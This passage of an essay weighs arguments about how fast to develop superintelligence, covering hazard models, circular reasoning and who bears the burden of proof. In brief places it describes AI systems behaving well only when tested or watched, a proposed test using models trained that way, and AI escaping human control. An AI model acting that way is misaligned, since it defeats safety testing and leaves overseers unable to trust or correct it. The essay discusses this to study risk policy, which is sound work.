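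In their model, technology determines how much society could consume, and a planner decides how much of that to give up for safety measures, such as pandemic detection and bans on profitable but risky products. While people are poor, extra goods matter a great deal to them, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. As they get richer, extra goods matter less and they have a better future to lose, so the planner gives up more and more and the hazard rate falls.

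Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar to them is divided by 2^γ. If γ is above 1, the cumulative hazard is finite and civilisation may survive indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain in the model even under the planner's best policy. In the model, γ is 1.5, a value taken from macroeconomic research. The simulated hazard rate peaks around 2050 and in the long run falls by about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

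Faster growth lowers the total risk here because less time is spent at each level of technology, and because the planner is more careful now when they expect a richer future. With the paper's figures, if growth were slower, with technology improving by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, safety would improve too slowly and catastrophe would again be certain.

The planner also changes the result for step risk. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifices. With the simulation's values of 2 for β and 1.5 for γ, the limit is 5 instead of 1. This higher limit depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety probably includes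 both kinds of measure. A method for detecting deception might work on every model, while a careful test covers only the model tested.

The authors admit that this reasoning assumes good policy. They write that acceleration may raise total risk if policy fails badly enough and for long enough, and they cite other researchers who think current spending on existential safety is far too low.

Time is an even bigger difficulty for AI. The graphs in the early draft covered hundreds of years. A commenter argued that if AI arrives in the next 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of wealth may never appear, but also thought that very fast growth could squeeze the whole curve into decades. Even if a takeoff of one or two years made governments much richer, they would have little time to turn the money into working safeguards.

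### Thorstad's doubt that safety will arrive

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the belief that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. People who hold this belief usually say that risk is high because technology has become so powerful. But future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

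The total risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If each century carries a 20 percent risk, humanity has a 64 percent chance of getting through two such centuries but only an 11 percent chance of getting through ten. Someone confident that safety follows the dangerous period therefore has a strong reason to get through it quickly, but Thorstad doubts that safety will follow.

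He considers the Kuznets curve probably the best argument for eventual safety, but he has several objections to the version in Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper. In that version, the danger comes from consumption, as it does with fossil fuels, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from advances in technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Finally, safety is a global public good, so a country that pays for it gets only part of the benefit and prefers to leave the work to others.

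Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that the newer model withstands the criticism. They are right about the role of consumption, because the hazard rate in the newer model depends directly on the level of technology. The asteroid objection is harder to answer, because the newer model assumes that people can always lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. That assumption fails if safety technology creates enough new dangers of its own. The public-good objection also still applies, because the model has a single planner rather than the nearly 200 governments that exist.

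Another argument for speed doesn't depend on optimism about safety. If safety will never arrive, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and if it will arrive, going faster brings it sooner. So speed either helps or makes no difference. This argument works when all the risk is state risk and protection keeps pace with technology. But the main worries about AI are that speed makes the steps riskier or leaves safety research behind, and the argument fails in either case.

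*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, offers a separate reason for hope, which is that people only have to survive the transition to superintelligence once. This may be a good reason to expect eventual safety, but it treats superintelligence as a step risk, and the strongest argument for speed applies only to state risk.

### One example with both kinds of risk

A simple calculation can combine state risk and step risk. In this example, state risk is 0.5 percent a month until superintelligence arrives. The step to superintelligence carries a cumulative hazard of 0.5 if nobody does any safety research, and safety research halves that hazard every *h* months. The pace adds nothing to the step risk, so delay lowers it only by giving researchers more time.

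Suppose *h* is 12. On a 12-month path, state risk contributes 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 and the step contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.31, or a 27 percent chance of catastrophe. On a 24-month path, state risk contributes 0.12 and the step 0.125, for a total of 0.245, or 22 percent. The results for other values are:

| Time for safety research to halve the step risk | Chance of catastrophe, 12-month path | Chance of catastrophe, 24-month path |
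|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 27 percent | 22 percent |
| 48 months | 38 percent | 38 percent |
| 120 months | 41 percent | 43 percent |
| No step risk at all | 6 percent | 11 percent |

The slow path is safer when safety research is moderately productive. The fast path is safer when the research achieves little or there is no step risk to reduce, and it can also be safer when the research is very productive. If *h* is 4 months, the first year of research removes seven-eighths of the step risk, and the total risk is 11.5 percent on the fast path and 12 percent on the slow one.

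A month of delay lowers the total risk when it removes more step risk than the state risk it adds. With *h* at 12, the month after the first year removes about 0.014 of step hazard and adds 0.005 of state hazard, so waiting clearly lowers the total. By about month 30, a month of delay removes only 0.005 of step hazard, and waiting longer raises the total risk. The best plan is then to go ahead, although the step still carries about an 8 percent risk. With *h* at 120, even the first month of delay removes only about 0.003, so waiting never lowers the total risk.

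Gan (2026) states the rule more generally in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The value of a month's delay is the remaining hazard multiplied by the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, minus the hazard of waiting that month. Gan equates this with a condition in earlier work by Binder (2021) and by Bostrom. In Bostrom's 2026 timing model, a later pause can be worth more than an early one.

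People can agree on the rule and still want to stop waiting at different times. Suppose a government fears defeat by a rival as well as the dangers that threaten everyone, so it puts its own state risk at 1 percent a month. With *h* at 12, it would go ahead after about 18 months, when the step still carried a 16 percent risk. That is a year too early for humanity as a whole.

The case for haste also depends on superintelligence ending the state risk if it turns out well. If nuclear weapons and engineered plagues remain just as dangerous afterwards, reaching superintelligence sooner doesn't shorten anyone's exposure to them. Both paths then carry the same state risk over any given period. The slow path has less step risk in the first three rows of the table, and speed makes no difference in the last row.

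The example uses a high state risk so that both answers are possible. Its 0.5 percent a month is about 6 percent a year, around 60 times the 0.1 percent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. At their rate, the 24-month path is safer unless safety research needs more than three centuries to halve the step risk. Anyone who argues for haste must therefore believe that the state risk is much higher, that the step risk is much smaller, or that safety research is almost useless. The state risk could be much higher during a takeoff, because the danger from AI models already in use, which Gan counts as state risk, could grow quickly as the models improve.

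Critics of slowing down usually assume a much smaller step risk. If superintelligence is benign, there is no step risk and the last row of the table applies. With *h* at 12, the slow path lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if superintelligence is dangerous and raises it by about 5.5 points if it is benign. The slow path is then safer only for someone who puts the chance of danger above about 53 percent. If state risk is a tenth as high, the threshold falls to about 6 percent.

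## Check whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Whether the slow path is safer depends on how likely superintelligence is to be dangerous. Many critics of slowing down say that its advocates assume the danger without establishing how likely it is. For example, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the scenario a persistent trope of science fiction and adds, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." If the critics are right, the argument about speed is circular, and no calculation can fix that.

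### What begging the question means

Someone begs the question when they argue from a premise that already contains the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, an argument that free speech is good for the state because the community benefits when everyone can speak freely. The premise only repeats the conclusion in other words. A single word can also assume the conclusion, as when someone calls capital punishment "murder" and concludes that it is wrong, which their opponents deny. Defining superintelligence as a system too powerful for anyone to control would likewise assume an answer to whether people could control it.

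These arguments are logically valid, so the philosophers Siegel and Biro locate the fault in how people could come to know the premises. For example, someone might argue that Fortesque went to Eton because all members of a committee went there and Fortesque is a member. If the only way to check the claim about all the members is to look up each one's school, nobody can accept it without first knowing where Fortesque went. But if a bylaw admits only people who went to Eton, reading the bylaw is enough to check the claim, and the same argument is good.

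A premise can be disputed without making the argument circular. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the usual case for danger in three parts: superhuman AI will probably have goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and AI with such goals could take control. She then lists gaps in this case. Image generators learned to draw faces without leaving off the noses, so AI may also learn human values closely enough. AI systems may care only about the near future. And people owe most of their power to knowledge shared and accumulated over generations, so high intelligence alone may bring less power than people making this case suppose. A reader convinced by these objections could reject the danger, but the argument about speed still wouldn't be circular, because the case for danger has its own reasons, most of which have nothing to do with how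 fast AI improves.

People sometimes call an argument circular when its fault is a false or unsupported premise. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff "fundamentally circular". In one of them, part of an AI system improves rapidly but adds nothing to overall performance until it passes a threshold, after which the whole system leaps ahead. The paper objects that this assumes rapid progress in the part that was holding the system back. It does, but engineers could measure that part's progress before any leap, so the premise can be checked without assuming the conclusion. Bostrom may well be wrong about how fast the part would improve, but that would make his premise false or unsupported, not his argument circular.

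### The objection and the reply

Extra time to prepare is useful only if there is a danger to prepare for. Fast progress leaves less time to do safety research, learn from accidents and pass laws, which matters because the resulting system might be dangerous. So anyone who cites the speed of AI progress as a reason to think AI is dangerous has already assumed the danger.

The objection is just as strong when stated in terms of probability. Evidence should change someone's mind about a claim only if it is either more or less probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Rapid progress seems about equally probable whether superintelligence will turn out benign or dangerous. If so, learning that AI models are improving tenfold a year should not change the probability of danger.

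The reply is that the argument about speed assumes only some chance of a danger that preparation would reduce. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous superintelligence ends in catastrophe 50 percent of the time after a rushed development and 30 percent of the time after a slow one. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, and learns that development will be rushed rather than slow, should raise the probability of catastrophe from 3 to 5 percent but leave the chance of danger at 10 percent. The argument assumes that there is a risk and concludes that rushing increases it.

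Time can also help people find out whether there is a danger. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes the ability to build AI safely from the ability to track how risky it is. A two-year delay might produce good evidence that the next systems are benign, and developers could then go ahead with more confidence. So extra time can be valuable even to someone who doubts the danger but isn't sure.

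MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, also argues that starting early loses very little if the dangers are as easy to avert as optimists think, while starting late loses a great deal if they are difficult. This is a good argument for beginning safety research before anyone has proved the danger. It is a weaker argument for slowing AI, because a slowdown also postpones whatever good AI would do.

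The reply does not show that the chance of danger is large. If someone puts that chance at one in a million, as with the bicycle, rushing adds only one chance in five million of catastrophe, and the other risks of waiting could easily exceed that.

An argument can also treat speed as evidence of danger without being circular. If competition makes developers choose designs they understand less well, then news of a race is a reason to think the resulting system is less likely to be benign. But this relies on a claim about how developers behave under pressure, which needs evidence from what they actually do.

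### A three-part test

To find out whether a particular argument begs the question:

1. Write out all its premises, including the unstated ones.
2. Delete any premise that restates the conclusion, or that nobody could know without already knowing the conclusion.
3. See what still follows.

Writing out the premises is necessary because speakers leave many of them unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them about AI. About 76 percent of the 1,943 conclusions they found depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts but left out about 40 percent of their definitions, and a definition can easily assume the conclusion.

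One of the extracted arguments comes from Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run, like building a perpetual motion machine. His premise that permanent control would amount to a "perpetual safety machine" comes close to restating the conclusion, so the argument should be assessed without it. The remaining premises are that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, that checking a program which rewrites itself can never give complete certainty, and that a catastrophe allows no second attempt. These support the claim that nobody can *guarantee* safety forever, but they do not show that control will fail, since plenty of software with bugs does its job without disaster.

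### Arguments for slowing down

The crudest argument for slowing down assumes its conclusion. The argument is that AI is dangerous because it is improving very fast, and technology that improves this fast is dangerous. The conclusion doesn't follow without the premise that fast-improving technology is dangerous.

Amodei's essay does better because, with its claims about speed removed, it still contains evidence of bad behaviour in real systems, namely the attack by OpenAI's agents. It also gives a separate reason to think extra time would help, which is that researchers can now learn a great deal from the faults of current models. A critic may reply that the agents' behaviour is weak evidence about superintelligence, but that objection doesn't show that the essay assumes its conclusion.

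AI Impacts argues that fast change could leave people with no real part in events. This argument is harder to judge, because speed is itself the source of the danger. If catastrophe includes an irreversible loss of human control, then the premise that people will permanently drop out of important decisions already describes a catastrophe. Without that premise, the argument is only that people need time to make deliberate choices and that faster events give them less. This is a way people could lose control, but how probable it is remains an open question.

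Metaphors can also assume the conclusion. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that Amodei wants to slow to about 50, when the only sensible choice is to stop. But the driver in this metaphor knows the canyon is near, which is what sceptics deny about AI. If the driver had no idea whether there was a canyon, slowing down in the fog would still be reasonable, but stopping might not be, especially with a sick passenger in the back.

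Häggström does not beg the question against Amodei, who agrees that there is a precipice somewhere, but he would against Huang or Trump. Lander University's *Petitio Principii* classes begging the question as a dialectical failure, one that occurs between people in a discussion, so whether an argument is fair can depend on its audience. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, similarly compares worrying that a halt to AI might never end to refusing help while on fire for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison may amuse readers who already think AI is an emergency, but it gives others no reason to think so.

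### Arguments for speed

The same objection applies to arguments for going faster. A common one is that delaying superintelligence would cause deaths, because superintelligence would cure diseases and people would die waiting for the cures. This assumes that superintelligence will help patients and not kill them. If the premise is limited to benign superintelligence, the conclusion becomes that delay would cause deaths if superintelligence is benign. That is true and important, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is benign.

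A defender of speed could instead accept the danger but deny that delay reduces it. If catastrophe is as likely after slow development as after rushed development, waiting loses lives for no benefit. This argument isn't circular, but it requires evidence that safety research achieves little, and people who praise the speed of AI progress seldom offer any.

Some replies to the argument assume the opposite conclusion. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* rejects gambling on superintelligence for the sake of the sick because the dice are "dramatically loaded against us". A reader who doubts the danger has no reason to accept that. The page also objects that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families at risk for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. This objection requires only some risk, though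 it is stronger if the risk is large.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, admits that superintelligence may be dangerous but argues that never building it would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk". The word "moderate" needs support, and so does the claim that a pause would scare off investors and probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little investment or progress. Grace thinks there is only a low risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. Here the two sides have a useful disagreement, because evidence about investment, past bans and revived technologies can bear on it without anyone first deciding whether superintelligence is dangerous.

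### The seat-belt argument

The post *why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress* tests the view that fast progress is dangerous with the example of the seat belt. If someone had invented it ten years earlier, thousands more people would have lived.

This is surely true of seat belts, but a seat belt's whole purpose is safety. Suppose, in round numbers, that cars became common in 1920 and seat belts in 1960, leaving forty years of driving without belts. Getting belts ten years earlier would have cut that to thirty years, but getting cars ten years earlier, with belts still arriving in 1960, would have raised it to fifty. Applying the seat belt example to AI assumes that AI is more like the belt than the car, which is the point in dispute.

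A commenter made much the same criticism, calling the argument a non sequitur and adding that car technology had got well ahead of car safety. The post's author replied that one technology rarely gets far ahead of the rest, because discoveries in one field spill over into others, and gave the example that the Romans could not have had a Manhattan Project. This reply suggests a better version of the argument, in which *all* progress runs twice as fast and the gap between cars and seat belts shrinks from forty years to twenty. But that version assumes safety would speed up as much as everything else, and forty years without seat belts suggests that safety does not always keep up. The author then agreed that faster progress in safety technology would have been the best remedy, which people who want to slow AI capabilities can also accept.

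### Is standing still safe?

Critics also accuse people who want to slow AI down of treating a halt as free of risk. The post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* credits the idea to Lewis Anslow, who describes a "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration". His example is the campaign against nuclear power. Where campaigners blocked reactors, power companies met growing demand for electricity by burning more coal, which harmed the environment. Similarly, the post argues that if AI development halted, existing models would go on spreading disinformation and displacing workers, without the extra productivity that might have paid for a basic income.

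This is a fair warning to anyone who compares AI with an imaginary world where nothing else goes wrong. The nuclear example shows why a proposal to slow down should state what would happen instead. But it doesn't settle the question for AI, because people could compare the familiar harm from coal with the harm from reactors, while nobody can yet measure the harm from superintelligence. The post concedes that standing still is not necessarily the greater danger and calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff".

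An argument for delay commits the fallacy only if it depends on the premise that waiting is safe. The earlier example with both kinds of risk did not depend on it, because it counted the extra state risk of the longer path. The charge also applies much better to a permanent freeze than to pacing. Amodei writes that under his plan "Progress will still seem fast".

Someone who accuses an argument of assuming its conclusion may also be making a hidden assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rightly criticize earlier economic models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". But as comments on Aschenbrenner's early draft made clear, halting progress would remove most of the danger if the danger comes from new inventions, and little of it if the danger comes from existing weapons. The claim that stagnation is risky therefore needs evidence as much as the claim that it is safe.

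### Models with the conclusion built in

Mathematics can make a circular argument harder to notice, because an assumption entered as a parameter may look like a finding in the results. Gan's 2026 model of pacing gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan took that figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and scaled the model's hazard to match it, so it is an input rather than a result. He says plainly that his numbers are not estimates, and he mentions much lower figures, including median answers of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

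The benefit of delay is partly an input as well. Gan also took the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of safety checks would cut the risk to about 40 percent, treated those checks as a 12-month pause, and set the productivity of safety research to produce that result. So the model is not independent evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same 40 percent judgment and calls its scenario illustrative. Any agreement between the two papers about the value of a pause therefore comes largely from that shared judgment.

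One result in Gan's paper is still useful after this test. When he replaced 75 percent with 25, 10 and 5 percent, and tightened the limit on monthly risk in proportion, the productivity that safety research would need did not change, so the result holds for readers who disagree widely about the danger.

Optimistic models can have the same weakness. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* presents Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model under a heading that includes "Why faster may be safer". But in the basic version of the model, speed improves the odds of survival only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that people who sped up progress on this basis would be acting on "blind hope". The version with a planner is not circular, because people can check whether real governments spend more on safety as their countries grow richer.

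The circularity objection therefore works against anyone who offers fast progress, or a model that already assumes the danger, as proof that superintelligence is dangerous. It doesn't refute the claim that fast progress would make a possible danger worse. A critic can accept that claim and still argue that the danger is too unlikely to justify slowing down. The two sides then have to decide which of them should produce the evidence.

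## Choose the null hypothesis

Choosing a null hypothesis settles who must produce the evidence. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so whichever claim becomes the null hypothesis may remain the default assumption for a long time.

### What a test can show

The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the idea in 1935 using the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four where the milk went in first. The null hypothesis is that she is guessing. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser would find the right four 1.4 percent of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against the null hypothesis. A poor score doesn't show that she has no ability, since she might usually be right but have a cold that day. Fisher insisted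 that an experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never establish it.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated a statistical test as a choice between two hypotheses. The tester can go wrong by rejecting a null hypothesis that is true or by keeping one that is false. If the null hypothesis is that an AI system is benign, the first mistake is a *false alarm*, which means treating a benign system as dangerous, and the second is a *miss*, which means treating a dangerous system as benign. Testers usually cap the rate of wrong rejections in advance, often at 5 percent, and then try to make the other mistake as rare as they can. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis, which here means catching a dangerous system.

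Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 1,000, and testers hold 100 conversations with it. They have about a 10 percent chance of seeing the behaviour. The model will probably pass, and the report that testers "found no evidence of danger" will be true but will provide almost no evidence that the model is safe. With 3,000 conversations, the chance of seeing the behaviour rises to 95 percent.

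This is a practical problem because, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out, developers rely heavily on searching for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it. A clean result would be even weaker evidence of safety if a future system behaved well during tests in order to pass them. More test conversations would then add almost no statistical power, since the system would behave well in all of them.

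Swapping the null hypothesis changes which mistake the test keeps rare. If the null hypothesis is "benign" and the cap is 5 percent, at most one in 20 benign systems is wrongly flagged as dangerous, but the test may miss most of the dangerous ones. If the null hypothesis is "dangerous", at most one in 20 dangerous systems passes, but the test may fail most of the benign ones. The model with 100 clean conversations passes under the first null hypothesis and fails under the second.

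### The rule of three

A record with no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

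The space shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Those flights put an upper bound of about 12 percent on the failure rate, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. Some NASA managers estimated the rate at one in 100,000. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the damage that engineers had seen on earlier flights. He wrote that the damage showed something was wrong and that the lack of a catastrophe so far was no guarantee about the next flight.

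There have been no trials of superintelligence. The chance of seeing no failures in zero trials is (1 − *p*)^0, which equals 1 for any failure rate *p*, so the record is consistent with every rate from zero to 100 percent. Trials of today's AI systems are evidence about superintelligence only to the extent that those systems resemble it, which needs a separate argument.

### Presuming that superintelligence is benign

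The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Koçak and colleagues, analyzing his argument, supply a premise he left unstated, that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. Andreessen also considers the worriers' arguments unfalsifiable and contradictory, because the worriers imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a programming mistake sends it off course.

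Calling a claim "extraordinary" does little to settle this dispute, because each side can say it about the other's claim. The post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that AI keeps improving, that intelligence always helps, that nobody knows how to align AI, that resources are finite and that nobody could stop a more intelligent opponent. It concludes that danger is the ordinary claim and safety the extreme one. A commenter replied that everybody thinks their own conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so by this standard nobody would ever be making an extraordinary claim. The same objection applies equally to Andreessen. Anyone who calls a claim extraordinary is giving it a low prior, and needs to defend that prior.

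*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) defends this null hypothesis by arguing that neither self-improving AI nor AI that schemes against its makers has appeared in 60 years, so people should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future. But for most of that time computers were far too weak to run either kind of AI, whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, so most of the record provides almost no evidence either way. The paper was also published before METR found that AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

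A better reason for this null hypothesis is that slowing AI requires governments to restrict people. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, argues that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case, and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. On this view, people may build things unless somebody shows good cause to stop them, much as the police may not lock someone up on suspicion alone.

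### Häggström's complaint about Popper

The philosopher Karl Popper stressed that some hypotheses are easier to refute than to prove. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) coined the word "vulgopopperian" for a person who exploits this asymmetry by declaring their preferred hypothesis the default and treating it as correct until someone conclusively proves the alternative.

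Häggström was criticizing two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. They assumed by default that human technology will not reach superintelligence by 2100. This differs from claiming that superintelligence is benign, though a critic can use the same tactic for either claim. According to Häggström, they treated superintelligence as the black swan, so only building one would count as refuting them. They dismissed all other evidence as showing a "mere logical possibility".

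Häggström answers by imagining an opponent who prefers the other hypothesis. The opponent argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a theorem showing that finding it would take a hopelessly long search. Until somebody shows that such an obstacle exists, the opponent says, we should assume that superintelligence is within reach. Häggström thinks this is just as arbitrary, and that the reasonable course is to treat the two hypotheses symmetrically.

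Dubhashi replied that he also ignored the non-zero chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had studied that risk, and that Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had given strong arguments that the probability of a catastrophe was small. Cosmic rays have been striking stars for billions of years with more energy than CERN's collider can produce, and the dense stars that should have trapped any dangerous black holes are still there. Nobody has comparable evidence about the risk from superintelligence.

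*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) predicts much more resistance today if physicists argue that an experiment is safe enough because its risk is no worse than natural extinction risks. It also argues that people shouldn't let every new risk hypothesis paralyse them. Before acting on one, it says, they should at least be confident of a lower bound on its probability and compare it with rival hypotheses about equally large dangers.

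Häggström's symmetry is right for deciding what to believe, but a regulator still needs a rule for cases where there isn't enough evidence, and his argument does not supply one. It does suggest that whichever null hypothesis the rule adopts, people should be able to test it before anyone builds and runs a superintelligence. If "superintelligence is benign" could be refuted only by a catastrophe, it is useless as a null hypothesis, because nobody would be left who could reject it. If "superintelligence is dangerous" could be refuted only by building and running one, adopting it amounts to a permanent ban.

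### Presuming that it is dangerous

Wasil and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to demonstrate "affirmative safety" by presenting evidence that their work keeps risks below limits set by a regulator. Their main reason is that people expect this of other dangerous industries. For example, the designer of an American nuclear reactor has to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues suggest an illustrative limit of one in 100,000 for AI escaping human control.

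By the rule of three, showing from trials alone that the risk of failure is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure, and people might not survive a superintelligence's first failure. Reactor designers can't rely on trials alone either, so they measure how often pumps and valves fail and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a meltdown. This works because engineers understand how a reactor's parts interact, but nobody yet has that understanding of a large AI model.

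Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour. In one proposed test, researchers train some models to follow instructions only when they think somebody is watching, and mix them with honest models that behave identically on the test questions. The developer then has to tell the two kinds apart by examining their internals. This would measure the power of the developer's tools, which ordinary safety testing seldom does. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found no example of research on models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

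*Safety Cases* (2024) borrows a method from six British industries, in which the developer sets out its whole argument that a system is safe so that others can challenge it. The argument may be that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. None of these arguments requires waiting for a disaster, so a developer could in principle reject the null hypothesis of danger beforehand.

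*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would apply the same presumption between countries. It relies largely on warnings from researchers and AI company leaders. Those warnings are a reason to demand evidence, but they don't show how much evidence should be enough. A standard that no developer could meet would in effect be a ban.

### Presuming that it is like earlier technologies

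Under this null hypothesis, superintelligence will bring the usual mixture of benefits, accidents and repairs, and people who are worried have to show why this case differs. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post about the economist Robin Hanson's views, includes an exchange about this idea. One side doubts that the chance of AI developing at a survivable pace is above 90 percent. The other replies that historical trends are the only basis anyone has offered for estimating such rates, and that listing logical possibilities is no substitute.

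The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument in 2016, calling "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry" because no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He argued that worriers need the stronger premise that AI has a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such systems on purpose, and the prospect scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

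Caplan is right that the worriers need the stronger premise. But his comparison with governments assumes that AI will not be much more capable than they are, and he did reject the idea that AI might gain ability very rapidly. Precedent is also a weaker guide to the burden of proof than it appears. Anyone may sell a new kind of chair, but the builder of a new airliner must prove that it flies safely. Treating AI like earlier technologies could therefore mean allowing it by default or requiring its developers to prove that it is safe.

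### Does radical uncertainty favour going ahead?

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. Nobody at the start of printing could have predicted its consequences, which included the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet anyone replaying history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat". Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also argues that people get gloomier the longer they argue about the future, because stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of how a complicated society holds together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

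The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work and finds a problem with each. The first is that things that kill all of humanity are so rare that vague arguments can't outweigh the base rate. But people can choose different base rates. None of a hundred or so major inventions has wiped people out, while by Alexander's count each more intelligent human species replaced the one before it. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a probability of 1 percent. But the outcomes may not be equally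 likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. The third is that people should give any unproven claim no chance of being true. Alexander says doctors made this mistake early in 2020, when they assumed that the new coronavirus did not pass between people because no studies had shown that it did.

His second answer can be extended. Even if every specific catastrophe is unlikely, the chance that one of them happens may not be small. Two hundred mutually exclusive scenarios with a probability of 0.1 percent each add up to 20 percent. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes, so it gives no reason for pessimism either. A comment under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* draws the natural conclusion that radical uncertainty should make both optimists and pessimists more moderate.

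Being hard to imagine does not make superintelligence safe, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a sceptic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something people cannot currently conceive of. The paper answers that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

Alexander wins the argument about uncertainty, but Cowen has another argument that doesn't depend on it. Cowen writes that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that a country that rejects AI may face the upheaval without the benefits. This claim about what happens if people wait needs evidence, but Alexander's starship example doesn't refute it.

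### Using probabilities and no null hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting under Caplan's post, agreed with him that "possibility" means nothing and that only probabilities matter. On this approach, no claim is favored by default. A person estimates how likely the danger is, considers how bad each mistake would be, and chooses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how this can work even for people who disagree about the estimate. It examines what maximum probability of an AI catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, without predicting the actual probability. Two people could agree that the limit is 1 percent while disagreeing about whether the risk from AI exceeds it.

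Weighing probabilities is the best method for one person making one decision, and a null hypothesis adds nothing to it. Decisions are harder for public institutions, where one official may put the probability of danger at 0.1 percent and another at 30 percent, and neither can prove the other wrong. A rule about who must provide what evidence lets them act without settling the disagreement, though probabilities still matter when people choose the rule.

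### How law and medicine place the burden

Other fields made this choice long ago.

| Field | Null hypothesis | Who must produce the evidence | Mistake the rule mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | The defendant is innocent | Prosecution | Punishing an innocent person |
| New drug | The drug has no effect | Manufacturer | Selling a useless drug |
| Non-inferiority trial | The new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin | Manufacturer | Replacing a good treatment with a worse one |
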